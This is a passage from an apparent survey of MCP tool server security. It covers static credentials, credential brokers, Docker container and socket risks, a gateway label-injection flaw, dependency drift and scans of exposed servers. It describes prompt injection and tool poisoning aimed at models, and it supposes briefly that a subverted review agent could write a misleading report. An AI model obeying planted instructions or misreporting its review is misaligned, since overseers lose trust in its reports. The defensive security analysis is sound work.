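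The Astrix wrapper keeps the key out of files, but the running server still has it, and so does anyone who takes over the server. The wrapper also needs its own login to open the vault. Skverer's claim that the wrapper leaves no exposed secrets on the machine is therefore too strong. Trend Micro's wrapper starts the server in a container, so anyone who can inspect that container through Docker can read the key.

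Removing a key from one place may leave copies elsewhere. GitGuardian analysed secrets that malware had collected from 6,943 machines, and GitGuardian's full report says that each live secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including build outputs and tool caches. (Some 59% of these machines were automated build servers, so the average may not hold for laptops.)

### How many servers need static keys

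The most quoted figures come from Skverer's study for Astrix. Skverer collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and used a language model to read their README files, which usually contain setup instructions. About 30% of the repositories were not real servers, so the results appear to describe roughly 3,600 servers rather than the 5,200 in the headline.

| What the README indicates | Share of servers |
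|---|---|
| Server needs credentials | About 88% |
| Static API key or access token | About 53% |
| OAuth | About 8.5% |
| Credentials of unclear type | 26.4% |

OAuth is a standard way to delegate access. The user logs in to the service through a browser, and the service issues a token with stated permissions, usually for a limited time.

The last three rows add up to the 88%, so the 53% is a share of all servers, equal to about 60% of those that need credentials. The unclear group is large enough to shift these figures but not the ranking, because OAuth would reach only 35% even if every server in that group used it.

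The individual percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Skverer thinks the model's judgement about whether a server needs credentials is the most likely to be wrong, and reports no manual check of the model's answers. The search also favoured repositories with many stars. On storage, Skverer reports that 79% of API keys reach the server through environment variables, but the model had trouble telling the variables apart from configuration files because the files usually supply them.

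In a larger collection of 19,402 servers, Oliveira and Fiser found that 9,294 (48%) recommended storing credentials in a ".env" file, a plain-text list of values for the program's environment. Their paper's title calls such credentials "hardcoded", but a .env file improves on hardcoding by keeping keys out of the program's code. However, it gathers several keys in one readable file. The 48% measures what the servers' instructions recommend, which may differ from what users do. The other 52% are not necessarily safe, since Oliveira and Fiser describe the usual alternative as a plain-text configuration file.

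Users can't always choose a safer way to handle credentials. Oliveira and Fiser wrote their wrapper because they found no way to make Claude Desktop fetch a key from a vault. A server also can't use OAuth if the underlying service doesn't offer it. Winterford and colleagues examined third-party plugins that connect Microsoft's Security Copilot to security software, and found that 75% supported API keys, 20% a username and password, and 5% OAuth. These plugins don't use MCP, so the protocol did not create the dependence on static keys.

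Two studies from 2026 give newer figures for OAuth, but mainly for how a client application logs in to a server, whereas Skverer examined how a server logs in to the service behind it. *Exposed by Design* found no OAuth on 91.8% of the internet-facing servers it audited. Zhou (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found that OAuth was the main method among remote servers that required a login, but all 119 OAuth servers tested had at least one flaw.

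Most of the organisations behind these numbers sell products that address the problem. Astrix and Okta sell products that manage credentials and access, while Trend Micro and GitGuardian sell scanners that find exposed secrets. This gives them an incentive to define the problem broadly, though it is no reason to dismiss their counts. Okta's example of a well-designed local server comes from Auth0, which Okta owns, but the design is sensible. The server keeps credentials in the macOS Keychain, deletes them when the administrator signs out, and grants no permissions until the administrator selects them.

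### Why one study finds 53% and another 0.26%

In Kraishan's census, the corrected share of servers with insecure secret handling was only 0.26% (95% interval 0.17% to 0.37%), or about 38 servers. This is compatible with Skverer's 53%, because Kraishan searched source code for unsafe treatment of secrets, whereas Skverer used a model to identify what users are asked to provide in the instructions.

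A server that reads a GitHub token from an environment variable counts towards the 53%, because it needs a static key, but not towards the 0.26%, because its code contains no key and Kraishan's scanner deliberately ignores the names of environment variables. The user may store the token in a file that every program can read, but neither study examined users' machines.

An earlier GitGuardian scan is more comparable to Kraishan's. According to NHIMG, which runs courses on machine credentials, GitGuardian examined 3,829 public repositories of tool servers and found at least one leaked secret in 5.2% of them, 20 times Kraishan's corrected figure. GitGuardian's repositories came from a different registry, Smithery, and its specialist scanner recognises many more kinds of key. Kraishan may also have missed some leaks by limiting the files scanned and excluding tests.

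One confirmed leak shows how much the choice of files can matter. The GitHub advisory *ogham-mcp had credentials embedded in published PyPI sdists* (2026) describes a tool server whose developer published 22 packages containing live credentials between February and April 2026. A build file contained passwords for three development databases, and a test for the function that hides keys used a real API key as sample input. Kraishan's rules would have excluded both files. The developer found the leak during an internal audit, replaced the credentials and saw no sign that anyone had used them.

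### Live keys in public files

The ogham-mcp keys belonged to the developer, but users also publish their own keys, often by uploading a project folder that contains a configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. The confirmed count is a minimum, because the rest include keys that GitGuardian couldn't test as well as keys that no longer worked. GitGuardian doesn't say how many configuration files contained no secrets, so neither number gives the share of users who leaked a key.

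Setup guides are partly responsible for exposed credentials. Popular guides show the key, or a database address that includes the password, in a file that developers commonly upload with their code. The registry mcp.so caused a similar mistake with its template for configuration examples, which has a field for a GitHub token. Li and Gao found that some server owners misunderstood the template and entered their own tokens, which the site then displayed. Such a token may let a stranger change the server's code.

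The newest counts cover a settings file from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is a client application rather than a tool server. When a developer approves a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the command, including any password in it, to this file in the project folder. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 011*, reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file in early November 2026. Apiiro judged that 1,122 of them (1.1%) held a real secret, but it did not test any of the secrets. The risk grows as approvals accumulate. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of the smallest files.

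GitGuardian's blog, which lists the finding alongside *What Five Months of the Enterprise Good Samaritan Program Taught Us* (2026), reports a much higher total of 31,088 secrets for the same file, of which 5,343 were valid when GitGuardian detected them. Apiiro found 1,379 different secrets in the current files, and 2,539 after adding file histories, shared settings and saved transcripts. GitGuardian's valid secrets alone are more than twice Apiiro's larger total. Differences in method may explain the gap. Apiiro counted only secrets that matched a known provider's format or passwords next to a public address, and an AI reviewer had to agree. GitGuardian also monitors uploads continuously, so its total may include keys that their owners have since removed.

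### What a thief gains from a token

The damage from a leaked key depends on what it gives access to and how long it works. For example, a developer with access to 40 GitHub repositories might connect a tool server that only needs to read one. A thief could then copy the server's token, and the developer might not notice for 30 days.

| | Long-lived token with full access | One-hour token for reading one repository |
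|---|---|---|
| What the thief can do | Read and change all 40 repositories | Read one repository |
| How long the token works | 30 days, or 720 hours | At most 1 hour |
| Exposure | 40 × 720 = 28,800 repository-hours | At most 1 repository-hour |
| What the developer must do | Revoke the token and check 40 repositories for changes | Treat the contents of one repository as known to the thief |

A long-lived token can remain usable for much longer than thirty days after it leaks. More than 64% of the leaked credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

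Repository-hours overstate the protection a short-lived token gives, though, because a thief who acts immediately can copy a repository in minutes. Nearly all of the protection against that thief comes from limiting the token to one repository. The one-hour limit helps against someone who finds the token later in a backup, a log or a public file. It does little against a subverted server that is still running, because the server will also receive the next token.

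OAuth also doesn't guarantee that a token is narrow in scope or short-lived, and these are separate choices. Many services issue a refresh token along with the short-lived one so that the user doesn't have to log in every hour. If a server stores both in the same file, a thief who takes it may be able to keep renewing access. In June 2025, Winterford and colleagues found that the remote servers they assessed gave the agent access to everything its user could reach. In Atlassian's official server, for example, an administrator could not let agents edit wiki pages while forbidding them to change tickets. Okta was promoting its own product to fill this gap at the time.

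### Credential brokers

A vault wrapper still gives the secret to the server. A credential broker doesn't. It is a separate program that holds the secret and makes the authenticated request on the server's behalf:

1. The server sends the broker a request for an online service, without a key or with a placeholder in its place.
2. The broker identifies the server and checks the request against its rules.
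3. It adds the real key and forwards the request to the service.
4. It returns the service's answer to the server, without the key.

If the broker works, neither the model nor the server has a key to leak. The broker has to run somewhere they cannot read, such as another account or machine, because a hostile server under the same account could open the broker's files.

Some similar-sounding tools protect less. Prismor's *TrapDoor*, a security vendor's blog post, describes a system for Claude Code in which the model writes a placeholder and a small program substitutes the real secret just before the command runs. A filter then removes the secret from the output. This hides the secret from the model, but the command still receives it and it remains on the user's disk. A filter that searches for the exact secret would also miss an altered copy. GitGuardian recommends that client applications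 hold the secrets and that servers request them for each query, which avoids permanent storage on the server but still gives the server the secret.

Even a true broker protects credentials from theft but not from misuse. A subverted agent can delete a database's records without knowing the password if the broker forwards its request. Like Hardy's compiler, the broker then uses its own authority for a purpose that somebody else chose. The broker also has to recognise which program is calling, which is difficult when several run under one account. It also concentrates many secrets in one place. A flaw in Smithery's hosting service, for instance, exposed keys belonging to thousands of customers.

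How much a broker limits a subverted agent therefore depends on its rules. In the GitHub example, a broker could hold the developer's full-access token but forward only requests to read the one repository. The agent could then access no more than it could with the one-hour token, and an attacker who took over the server would not get a token. Like the hardened container, though, the broker would not control what the model did with the text it received.

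## Inspection of container images and launch settings

How far a container limits a tool server depends on settings in both the image and the launch command. The image contains the server's files and sets the default account it runs under. The launch command sets the mounts, extra privileges and network access. For a local tool server, that command is usually in the client application's configuration file, and users often copy it from the server's published instructions. An audit that inspects only images therefore misses most of the settings that determine what the server can reach.

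### Settings that widen a container's reach

The safer settings in this table largely follow the checklist for tool servers in *Using Containers to Secure Your MCP Infrastructure* (Oliveira and Fiser, 2025).

| Setting | What it grants | Why a developer chooses it | Safer setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root user | Control of the container's files, and root's account number on mounted ones | It is the common default and avoids permission errors | An ordinary user, with no way to gain more rights |
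| Privileged mode | All capabilities and host devices, without the default filters | To run Docker inside a container | Off, with single capabilities added if necessary |
| Added capabilities | Parts of root's power, such as tracing processes | Debugging and network tools need them | Drop all, then add back what the task needs (often nothing) |
| Host folders | Reading the files and, by default, changing them | The server works on the user's documents or logins | One folder, read-only if possible |
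| Docker control socket | Control of all containers and, through new ones, the host machine | The server manages Docker | No socket |
| Shared process or memory namespace | A view of the host's processes, or use of its shared memory | Debugging, or fast data exchange between programs | Private namespaces |
| Host network | Services that listen only on the machine itself | It is an easy way to reach a local database | A separate network |
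| Open outgoing network | The internet and often the local network | It is the default, and many servers call online services | No network, or only the addresses the server needs |

Running as root matters most when the container also mounts a host folder. Docker can map root inside the container to an ordinary account on the host, but does not do so by default. Without this mapping, a server running as root is also treated as root when it opens files in the mounted folder. On a Linux machine, it may then be able to change files that the user who started it could not. If the mount covers the whole disk, the server can alter the host's file system without escaping the container.

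Privileged mode removes several protections at once. Docker warns that a privileged container "is not a securely sandboxed process" and can take control of the host. Developers who need one extra capability are better off adding only that one.

Default launch settings create other risks. According to Docker's *Running containers*, a container can make outgoing connections, use as much memory as it needs and write to any mounted host folder unless the launch command restricts it. These defaults are convenient for a developer's own web application but permissive for a tool server written by a stranger.

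If a developer publishes a container's port without specifying a local address, Docker opens it on all the machine's network interfaces. Docker notes that this happens even if the user has set UFW, a common Linux firewall tool, to block that port, because Docker manages its own firewall rules. A developer who only wanted to test a server locally may have opened it to the office network.

Even a fairly ordinary container can help, though. Oliveira and Fiser ran a browser-control server in one and asked it for the system's list of user accounts, and it returned the container's list. An unsandboxed server would have returned the host machine's list, and similar requests could have returned SSH keys or cloud logins.

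### The Docker control socket

Docker works through a daemon, a background program that normally runs as root. Other programs send it instructions through the control socket, a special file on the host machine. A program inside a container that can use the socket can have the daemon start a second container with any settings, including root rights and a mount of the host's whole disk. Limits on the first container don't carry over to the second. Docker therefore advises letting only trusted users control the daemon.

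On Macs and Windows machines, Docker Desktop runs the daemon inside a virtual machine. A process that controls the daemon's socket has root in that virtual machine and can access the files the user shares with it, which may include most of the user's important files.

A server that manages Docker for an agent needs a connection to a Docker daemon. The page *docker-mcp-server*, by the software security company Socket, lists one such server with about 1,000 downloads a week. The server's tools create containers, run commands inside them, build images and manage secrets. When installed directly, the server finds Docker's control socket by itself, while the published launch command for the container version mounts the socket. The container version saves the user from installing Python and other tools, but it adds little isolation because the mounted socket gives it access to the daemon, which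 the same instructions describe as root-equivalent.

Docker MCP Server's *Security Policy* also describes access to the Docker socket as "equivalent to root access on the host system". It recommends running the server in a container "with limited privileges", but its example mounts the socket in that container. The example also makes the container's own files read-only and prevents its processes from gaining new privileges. These restrictions are sensible, but they don't apply to the containers that the Docker daemon would start on the server's behalf.

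Mounting the socket itself as read-only doesn't solve this either. Y-Security's *Docker Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy of guidance from the security nonprofit OWASP, warns that it only makes an attack harder. A program can still send instructions through the socket because the restriction only protects the socket as a file.

Most tool servers don't manage Docker, so they don't need the socket. For a server that does manage Docker, the user can connect it to a daemon on a separate machine that holds nothing else of value, or run Docker in rootless mode, which gives the daemon an ordinary user's rights. Docker MCP Server also suggests authorization plugins, which check requests before the daemon carries them out.

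The server on Socket's page also has a read-only mode, which withholds every tool that can change something. A model misled by a planted instruction then has no destructive tool to call, but an attacker who takes over the server's process can still use the socket. Oliveira and Fiser found read-only features in 6,032 of the 22,000 tool server repositories they analysed, and not all of them worked properly. Some relied on the model to obey a tool's description, and others had filters that a reworded request could get around. Oliveira and Fiser recommend giving the server a read-only token for the data source, so that the service itself refuses changes.

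Leaving the socket out of the launch command keeps a container from the Docker daemon only if Docker blocks other routes to it. In August 2025, Docker fixed a flaw in Docker Desktop that let a malicious container reach the daemon without a mounted socket and start more containers. Enhanced Container Isolation, Docker's optional hardening feature, did not prevent this. That feature can also restrict which commands a container sends through a mounted socket, but Docker Desktop 4.46.0 did not enforce those restrictions. An update fixed this in September 2025.

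### How many images run as root

No public audit appears to have measured what share of tool server images run as root or what share of tool servers mount the control socket. Both figures are central to judging host privileges.

The closest substitute is Oliveira and Fiser's count of build files. Of the 22,000 repositories, 5,414 contained a Dockerfile, which gives Docker the instructions for building an image and can name the account the server runs under.

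| Account in the Dockerfile | Repositories | Share of 5,414 |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user | 1,276 | 23.6% |
| Root | 96 | 1.8% |
| None, so the base image decides | 4,042 | 74.7% |

Oliveira and Fiser point out that base images commonly default to root. Between 1.8% and 76.4% of these Dockerfiles would therefore produce an image that runs as root, and the share is probably much nearer the top of that range. The count doesn't measure how people run the servers, because a launch command can make a root image run as a non-root account, or the reverse. Three quarters of the repositories had no Dockerfile, and many users of those servers presumably run them directly on the host machine.

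Researchers could fill the first half of this gap fairly easily by downloading public images and checking which user account each one specifies. That wouldn't reveal whether the control socket is mounted, because the mount is set in the launch command. Finding that out would take a survey of setup instructions, like Skverer's for credentials, or of the configuration files on users' machines.

### Docker's catalogue and gateway

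Most users won't work through the container settings for every server they install. Docker offers to do it for them with a catalogue of packaged servers and a gateway that launches them. The client application connects only to the gateway. When the model calls a tool, the gateway finds the right server, starts it in a container if necessary, supplies its credentials and forwards the call, according to Docker's *MCP Gateway*.

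Docker itself builds and signs the images in the main part of the catalogue and includes a list of the software in each one. A signature lets a user check that Docker built the image and that nobody has altered it since. By default, the gateway blocks calls that contain recognisable secrets, and each server gets one processor, 2 GB of memory and no access to the host's files. Users choose which servers have host files mounted.

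Sharing host folders with a server can undo much of the default isolation. The sample configuration in Docker's announcement of the gateway gives a file server access to the user's entire home folder, where programs often keep SSH keys and logins.

The network default is less clear. InfoQ's *A Security Nightmare*, a news report from August 2025, states that the catalogue's servers have no outgoing network access by default. However, Docker's list of gateway options shows no default for the options that block forbidden network destinations and verify signatures. It shows "true" for secret blocking, which suggests that the other two are off unless something turns them on. Docker Desktop, which starts the gateway automatically, may turn them on. Anyone relying on these protections would need to check the running configuration.

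Packaging a server safely also requires knowing what code is in it. Docker (2025) says it ties each server it builds to one commit, an exact revision of the source code. An automated process looks for newer revisions every night and proposes updates. AI agents then review each change for malicious or risky behaviour, and people make the final decision. By December 2025, the reviews had found logic errors with security implications but nothing malicious.

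The review system's operators don't trust its agent, since hostile code could contain instructions aimed at it, so they run it in a restricted container. The agent gets a temporary copy of the code, which it can read but not change. It can write only to one output folder, from which a separate program takes two files with fixed names and deletes everything else. The container has no direct internet access, and a proxy outside it adds the API key to requests for the model. A subverted agent can still write a misleading report, which is one reason for keeping people in charge.

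### The 2026 flaw in the gateway

The gateway needs authority over Docker, so a mistake in how it chooses settings can be worse than a mistake in one server. Docker disclosed such a mistake, CVE-2026-55887, in June 2026. *Argument injection via OCI image label YAML in Docker MCP Gateway* (2026), a notice from CERT-Renater, the French research network's security team, contains the full advisory.

An image can carry labels, which are notes that its author attaches. The gateway read one of these labels to learn about the server, but loaded it into a record that also held launch settings, including the mounts, the user account and the network rules. It then built the launch command from that record without checking where each setting came from. The author of a malicious image could therefore use the label to make the gateway start the image as root, with the host's whole disk or the control socket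 mounted.

The gateway was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The image had no authority over the host, but the gateway used its own authority to carry out the image's requests. The gateway's rule against processes gaining privileges inside a container made no difference, because the container had the privileges from the start.

The flaw affected versions from 0.21.0 until 0.42.2, which fixes it by taking only descriptive information from the label. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026) lists the same affected range. An attack required the user to refer to a malicious image directly or use a catalogue that drew its information from one, so people who used only the images that Docker builds were probably at much less risk. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026), Docker received the report on May 20, 27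 days before it published its advisory.

Image labels had already caused a problem in another Docker product, the AI assistant Ask Gordon. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February 2026 that the assistant could mistake text in a label for instructions and call tools accordingly. The gateway's problem, by contrast, arose because ordinary code accepted untrusted settings, so a model better at recognising planted instructions would not have prevented it.

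The channel a gateway uses can expose every server behind it to attack. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025) describes an earlier flaw that let a malicious web page operate those servers through the user's browser if the gateway was listening for network connections. The default channel, standard input and output, was not vulnerable. The gateway now uses an authentication token for local network connections to prevent such attacks.

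### Launch commands that fetch new code

Even carefully chosen settings apply to whatever code the launch command starts, and launchers such as npx can fetch a new version each time. Docker's *Securing Model Context Protocol* describes running such downloads directly on the host machine as the common early pattern. The instructions on Socket's page use uvx, the Python equivalent of npx, without a version number by default, but they explain how to add one.

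Docker images raise a similar problem. If the launch command names no version, Docker uses the tag "latest", which the publisher can move to a new image at any time. Docker normally downloads an image only if the machine has no copy, so "latest" in practice means the version that was newest at the first download. Two colleagues with identical configurations may run different code, and one may keep a version with a known flaw for months. Launching the image by its digest, a fingerprint of its contents, ensures both run the same code, but somebody still has to update the digest when the publisher fixes a flaw.

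For packages, specifying a version may not be enough, because a server typically relies on dozens of other packages, called dependencies, which have their own versions. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports a test by the network security company Corelight, in which one server on an administrator's workstation was set to a fixed release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including its cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

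This happened because uvx ignored the project's lock file, which lists an exact version and fingerprint for every dependency, and worked out suitable versions again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. The administrator's AI assistant started one server 162 times in a week, and most of those starts reused a stored copy instead of rebuilding. But the store held 19 builds of the same release, about one for every two days of the test.

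New dependencies run with the server's full access. In one week, the tool servers on this workstation connected over 1,600 times to 11 management systems, one of which controlled the firewall. An attacker who took over one of the dependencies could have used the same logins. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes how attackers published malicious versions of 18 JavaScript packages, some of them indirect dependencies of the official MCP development kit. In June 2026, according to Zorz, a worm infected MCP-themed Python packages and tried to steal keys for AI coding assistants. A malicious version may be online for only minutes or hours, so frequent rebuilding increases the chance of downloading one.

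Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or image build. The risk differs between these cases, because a built image keeps its packages, whereas a launcher may fetch new ones while the agent is in use. The sample is too small and too loosely chosen to give a rate for all tool servers. James Lagermann, who ran the test, said every administrator he had spoken to used at least one server with the problem, but he didn't say how many administrators that was.

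The finding also limits what Docker's commit rule can guarantee. A commit identifies the server's own source code. Unless the build follows a lock file, two images built from the same commit can contain different dependencies, which a review of the commit won't cover. Each image's digest and software list apply to the finished image, including its dependencies.

Corelight then froze five servers by installing each one once from a lock file, starting it directly and switching off update checks. Over the next two weeks the five started 457 times, and their packages never changed. Freezing also keeps out security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of them were important for security. A nightly check scans the servers Lagermann maintains for known vulnerabilities, and he updates them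 the next morning if it finds one.

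## Probes of servers reachable from the internet

If a tool server accepts connections from the internet and requires no login, anyone who connects can call its tools, and every call runs with the server's host privileges. If one of those tools runs commands, a stranger can use it without finding a flaw in the code. Pinning the server's version and choosing its container settings carefully do not control who can use it.

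A login also lets a server give different callers different rights. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) distinguishes calls that should run with the caller's own rights from automated calls that should run under a service account, which belongs to a program. A server that can't identify its callers has to treat them all alike, so a stranger usually gets the same access as the owner.

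The Model Context Protocol specification makes authorization optional. Cruz suspected that this might have left thousands of servers open, and searched for them on behalf of the security company Bitsight (*Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?*). SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Bitsight counted roughly 1,000 servers without any authorization.

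Open tool servers are also easier to use than most open services. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* notes that a server returns a full list of its tools and their inputs on request, and that one generic client works with any server. On some servers, an ordinary-looking tool passes requests to a language model that can run commands, so a caller who is supposed to request a cost report may be able to get the model to run commands instead. Strangers already look for such servers. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) describes scans found in 14 days of logs from one small, ordinary web host.

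### How many live servers require a login

Zhou's team collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They sent each address the opening message of an MCP session and kept those that gave a valid reply, which left 7,973 live servers. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that only one was not an MCP server.

Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) required no login, 2,312 (29.00%) used a static token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. The team did not sort the servers by what their tools could do, so the 40.55% includes servers that only do harmless lookups as well as any with file or command access.

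The team looked more closely at a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database. Anyone who connected could query over 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The team reported it to the owner. They don't say how many servers they selected, so this case shows that serious exposure occurs but not how often.

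A login helps only if it works properly. Of the 119 OAuth servers that the team tested in detail, 114 let anyone register a client application with any return address. An attacker who tricked a user into approving a login could then receive the access meant for the user's own application. The remedy is to accept only approved return addresses. The team reported the flaws they confirmed, and nine of the vulnerabilities in the study received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known flaws. (A comparison table in *Exposed by Design* wrongly lists the study as having disclosed nothing.)

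These 119 servers are not typical of all 2,428 OAuth servers. The team tested only servers that register new client applications automatically, and had to drop 316 because strict company access controls kept the team out. The sample therefore probably excludes the best-protected servers.

All these results also predate the July 28, 2026 revision of MCP's authorization specification. Descope (2025), a login software vendor's guide that has since been updated, describes that revision as the most significant so far.

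### What *Exposed by Design* tested

In *Exposed by Design*, the independent researcher Nicolás Padilla tested how live servers behave. Padilla collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including public logs of website certificates, GitHub, package registries, MCP catalogues and internet search engines. A program then sent each candidate an MCP opening message. Four runs between July 15 and 24, 2026 confirmed 640 different servers, and Padilla ran the full set of tests on 414 of them.

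The testing program, Corvus, has 34 modules. Thirteen examine what a server publishes about itself, such as its tool descriptions, and the other 21 interact with the server. One of these requests the list of tools twice to see whether it changes without notice, and others send unusual inputs to see whether they reach a command, a database or an internal address.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Servers | Share of 414 |
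|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | No OAuth | 380 | 91.8% |
| Malformed messages | Accepting messages that break the protocol's format | 52 | 12.6% |
| Tool poisoning | Instructions to the model in tool descriptions, or tools that change without notice | 47 | 11.4% |
| Command injection | Input that may end up in a command or database query | 38 | 9.2% |
| Input rules | Accepting input that bypasses a tool's declared format | 31 | 7.5% |
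| Request forgery | Contacting internal addresses on a stranger's behalf | 29 | 7.0% |
| Resource addresses | Requests that may reach files outside the intended area | 24 | 5.8% |
| Prompt injection | Output that can carry planted instructions to the model | 22 | 5.3% |
| Token exposure | Secrets in replies or error messages | 18 | 4.3% |
| Supply chain | Signs of risky dependencies | 14 | 3.4% |

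The term "unauthenticated servers", used for the 91.8% in the paper's discussion, can mislead because many servers without OAuth use a static token or an API key. In the only run that recorded whether callers could use tools without credentials, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (22.8%) allowed it.

The selection of servers also raises the 91.8%. The tests excluded servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error, as a server that enforces OAuth correctly often would. In Zhou's larger collection, which includes such servers, about 70% lacked OAuth.

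The other rows deserve caution because they are automated results and Padilla did not measure the modules' precision. The nine rows below authentication add up to 275 failures, while manual checks found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. The ratio of the two isn't the precision, since one report can cover software that runs on several servers. Tool poisoning in 11.4% of servers is also hard to reconcile with the registry census, where Kraishan found none in 14,353. The table has no row for access control on individual tools, although three modules tested it.

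The evidence for the manually confirmed cases also varies in strength. In a document search server, a test input made the reply much larger than normal, which is good evidence that input reached the database unchecked. The maintainer has released a fix. In another server, a request for an internal cloud address, from which programs can obtain login credentials, took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request. This suggests that the server tried to contact the address, but Padilla's conclusion that the credentials were accessible goes further than the delay can support, because a request that gets no answer also takes a long time.

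Padilla reported the 68 vulnerabilities through GitHub's advisory system, or in a repository issue if the project had no private channel, and gave maintainers 90 days before publication. By the time of the paper, 19 advisories were public and 49 were still under embargo. Most of the servers belonged to individual developers. Some fixed the problem within 24 hours, others did not reply for weeks, and some had abandoned their code while copies were still running.

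Many servers also go offline before anyone can report a problem. Of the 464 confirmed on July 21, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered three days later. Test deployments, laptops and free hosting that shuts down when idle probably explain much of this. Only 9 of the 41 servers rated critical, which the paper describes as offering command execution without a login, stopped answering, compared with 184 of the other 423.

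### Open services and what they offer

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* is the best source on what open servers offer. Censys, which scans the whole internet, began looking for MCP in April 2026. By April 28 it had found 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses. Of those addresses, 1,871 hosted more than one service, and one hosted 177. By May 6 the total had passed 21,000. Most of that increase probably came from a new scanner catching up, so it is weak evidence of how fast people were deploying servers.

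Censys listed tools on 11,379 of the 12,520 services without logging in. It then sorted services by matching the tools' names against patterns:

| Kind of service | Services | Share of 12,520 |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 1,056 | 8.4% |
| System control, such as running commands or managing processes | 687 | 5.5% |
| Financial market data and trading | 411 | 3.3% |
| News | 388 | 3.1% |
| Email and notifications | 145 | 1.2% |

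About 90 services had a tool whose name plainly means "run a command". The news services and most of the financial ones only look up information. Censys has no category for access to the host machine's files, and its categories cover fewer than half of the services. The true number with file or command access could therefore be much higher than 687.

It could also be lower, because Censys never called a tool. A listed command tool may not work, or may require a token when called. Some servers are probably decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. One of these appeared on 18 hosts and advertised a company's production database settings and API keys, none of which looked genuine.

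Other servers looked real. One, apparently running on someone's personal laptop, offered a full command line and access to the clipboard. An outsider who could use those tools would have much the same access as the laptop's owner, including to any password the owner had just copied.

*Exposed by Design* also reports the number 687, as its count of tools that run commands without a login on its 640 servers. The match may be a coincidence, but the figure doesn't fit well with the rest of the paper. The three runs that recorded critical ratings found 17, 41 and 35 critical servers. That is at most 93 different servers, which would need to average more than seven such tools each. The counts of critical servers are safer to rely on.

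### Registry entries with lapsed or home addresses

OX Security, a software security company, began its survey by collecting 15,465 tool server entries from registries and reducing them to 5,095 different hostnames, the names used to reach machines on the internet. An OX researcher describes the survey in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), which mentions five registries, whereas Muncaster (2026) lists three in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*.

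OX examined where the hostnames led. The published figures do not include how many servers required a login or what their tools could do, so the 15,465 is not a count of live or exposed servers.

About 2.3% of the hostnames, or roughly 117, no longer led to a server. Six of them were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A new owner would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server, including any data or tokens in them. Users would be connected to a malicious remote server without having changed anything, though the new owner would gain no access to the old server's machine. As with abandoned GitHub account names, registries could reduce the risk to users by continuing to check ownership, and client applications could then remove servers whose entries have lapsed.

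Another 0.45%, or about 23 hostnames, used consumer tunnelling services such as ngrok. A tunnel gives a program on a private machine a public address, even if the home router blocks incoming connections. OX concludes that these servers run on personal machines. This is likely, but developers also use tunnels on rented machines. An open server on a personal machine puts its owner's documents and keys at risk, whereas a machine rented for one purpose may hold little else of value.

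### What an ethical probe can't test

A probe can show whether a server responds, whether it requires a login and what tools it lists. To learn what those tools can access, a researcher would have to run them on someone else's machine.

The studies differed in how far they probed the servers. Censys only read the tool lists. Zhou's team tested logins with their own accounts and stopped before any step that would have taken over someone else's account. Padilla called tools, but sent only harmless test commands, kept no data and skipped tests that might overload a server. On shared hosting, the scanner made at most three connections at a time.

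None of these methods reveals which account the server runs under, its mounts, its stored secrets or what else the machine can connect to on its internal network. Two servers that both list a tool for running commands would look the same from outside even if one were in a hardened container with no mounts and the other ran as root on a company machine that holds the keys to a customer database. On the first, a stranger could do little more than waste processor time.

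Researchers can examine all this by installing servers on their own machines, but this tests their own account and settings rather than the owner's. Owners can check this best because they can connect to their server from outside without credentials and look up its account, mounts and network rules from inside.

These probes cannot detect local servers that communicate over standard input and output, and Padilla notes that they may be the majority. The probes also miss servers that listen only on an office or home network. Muncaster mentions a June 2025 report by Backslash Security, which examined 7,000 servers and found hundreds open to anyone on the same local network.

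### Why the live rates don't match the census

In the registry census, Kraishan estimated from source code that 6.83% of servers were exposed to the network without authentication. The live studies give much higher rates, but they count different things.

| Study | Unit counted | Number | Login | File or command access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Live servers | 7,973 | 40.55% required none | Not classified |
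| Censys | Live services | 12,520 | 11,379 listed tools without one | 687 offered system control; files not classified |
| *Exposed by Design* | Live servers | 640 | 106 of 464 in one run required none | 41 rated critical in the same run |
| OX Security | Registry entries | 15,465 | No rate published | No rate published |
| Kraishan | Registered servers with available code | 14,353 | 9.57% flagged, 6.83% after correction | Not classified |

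A registered server is a program that people can install, while a live server is one running copy. Censys found 319 services with identical tools, apparently all from one local government project, which a registry would probably list once, if at all. Another 6,043 services each had a unique set of tools, which suggests that many were custom-built and may never have appeared in a registry.
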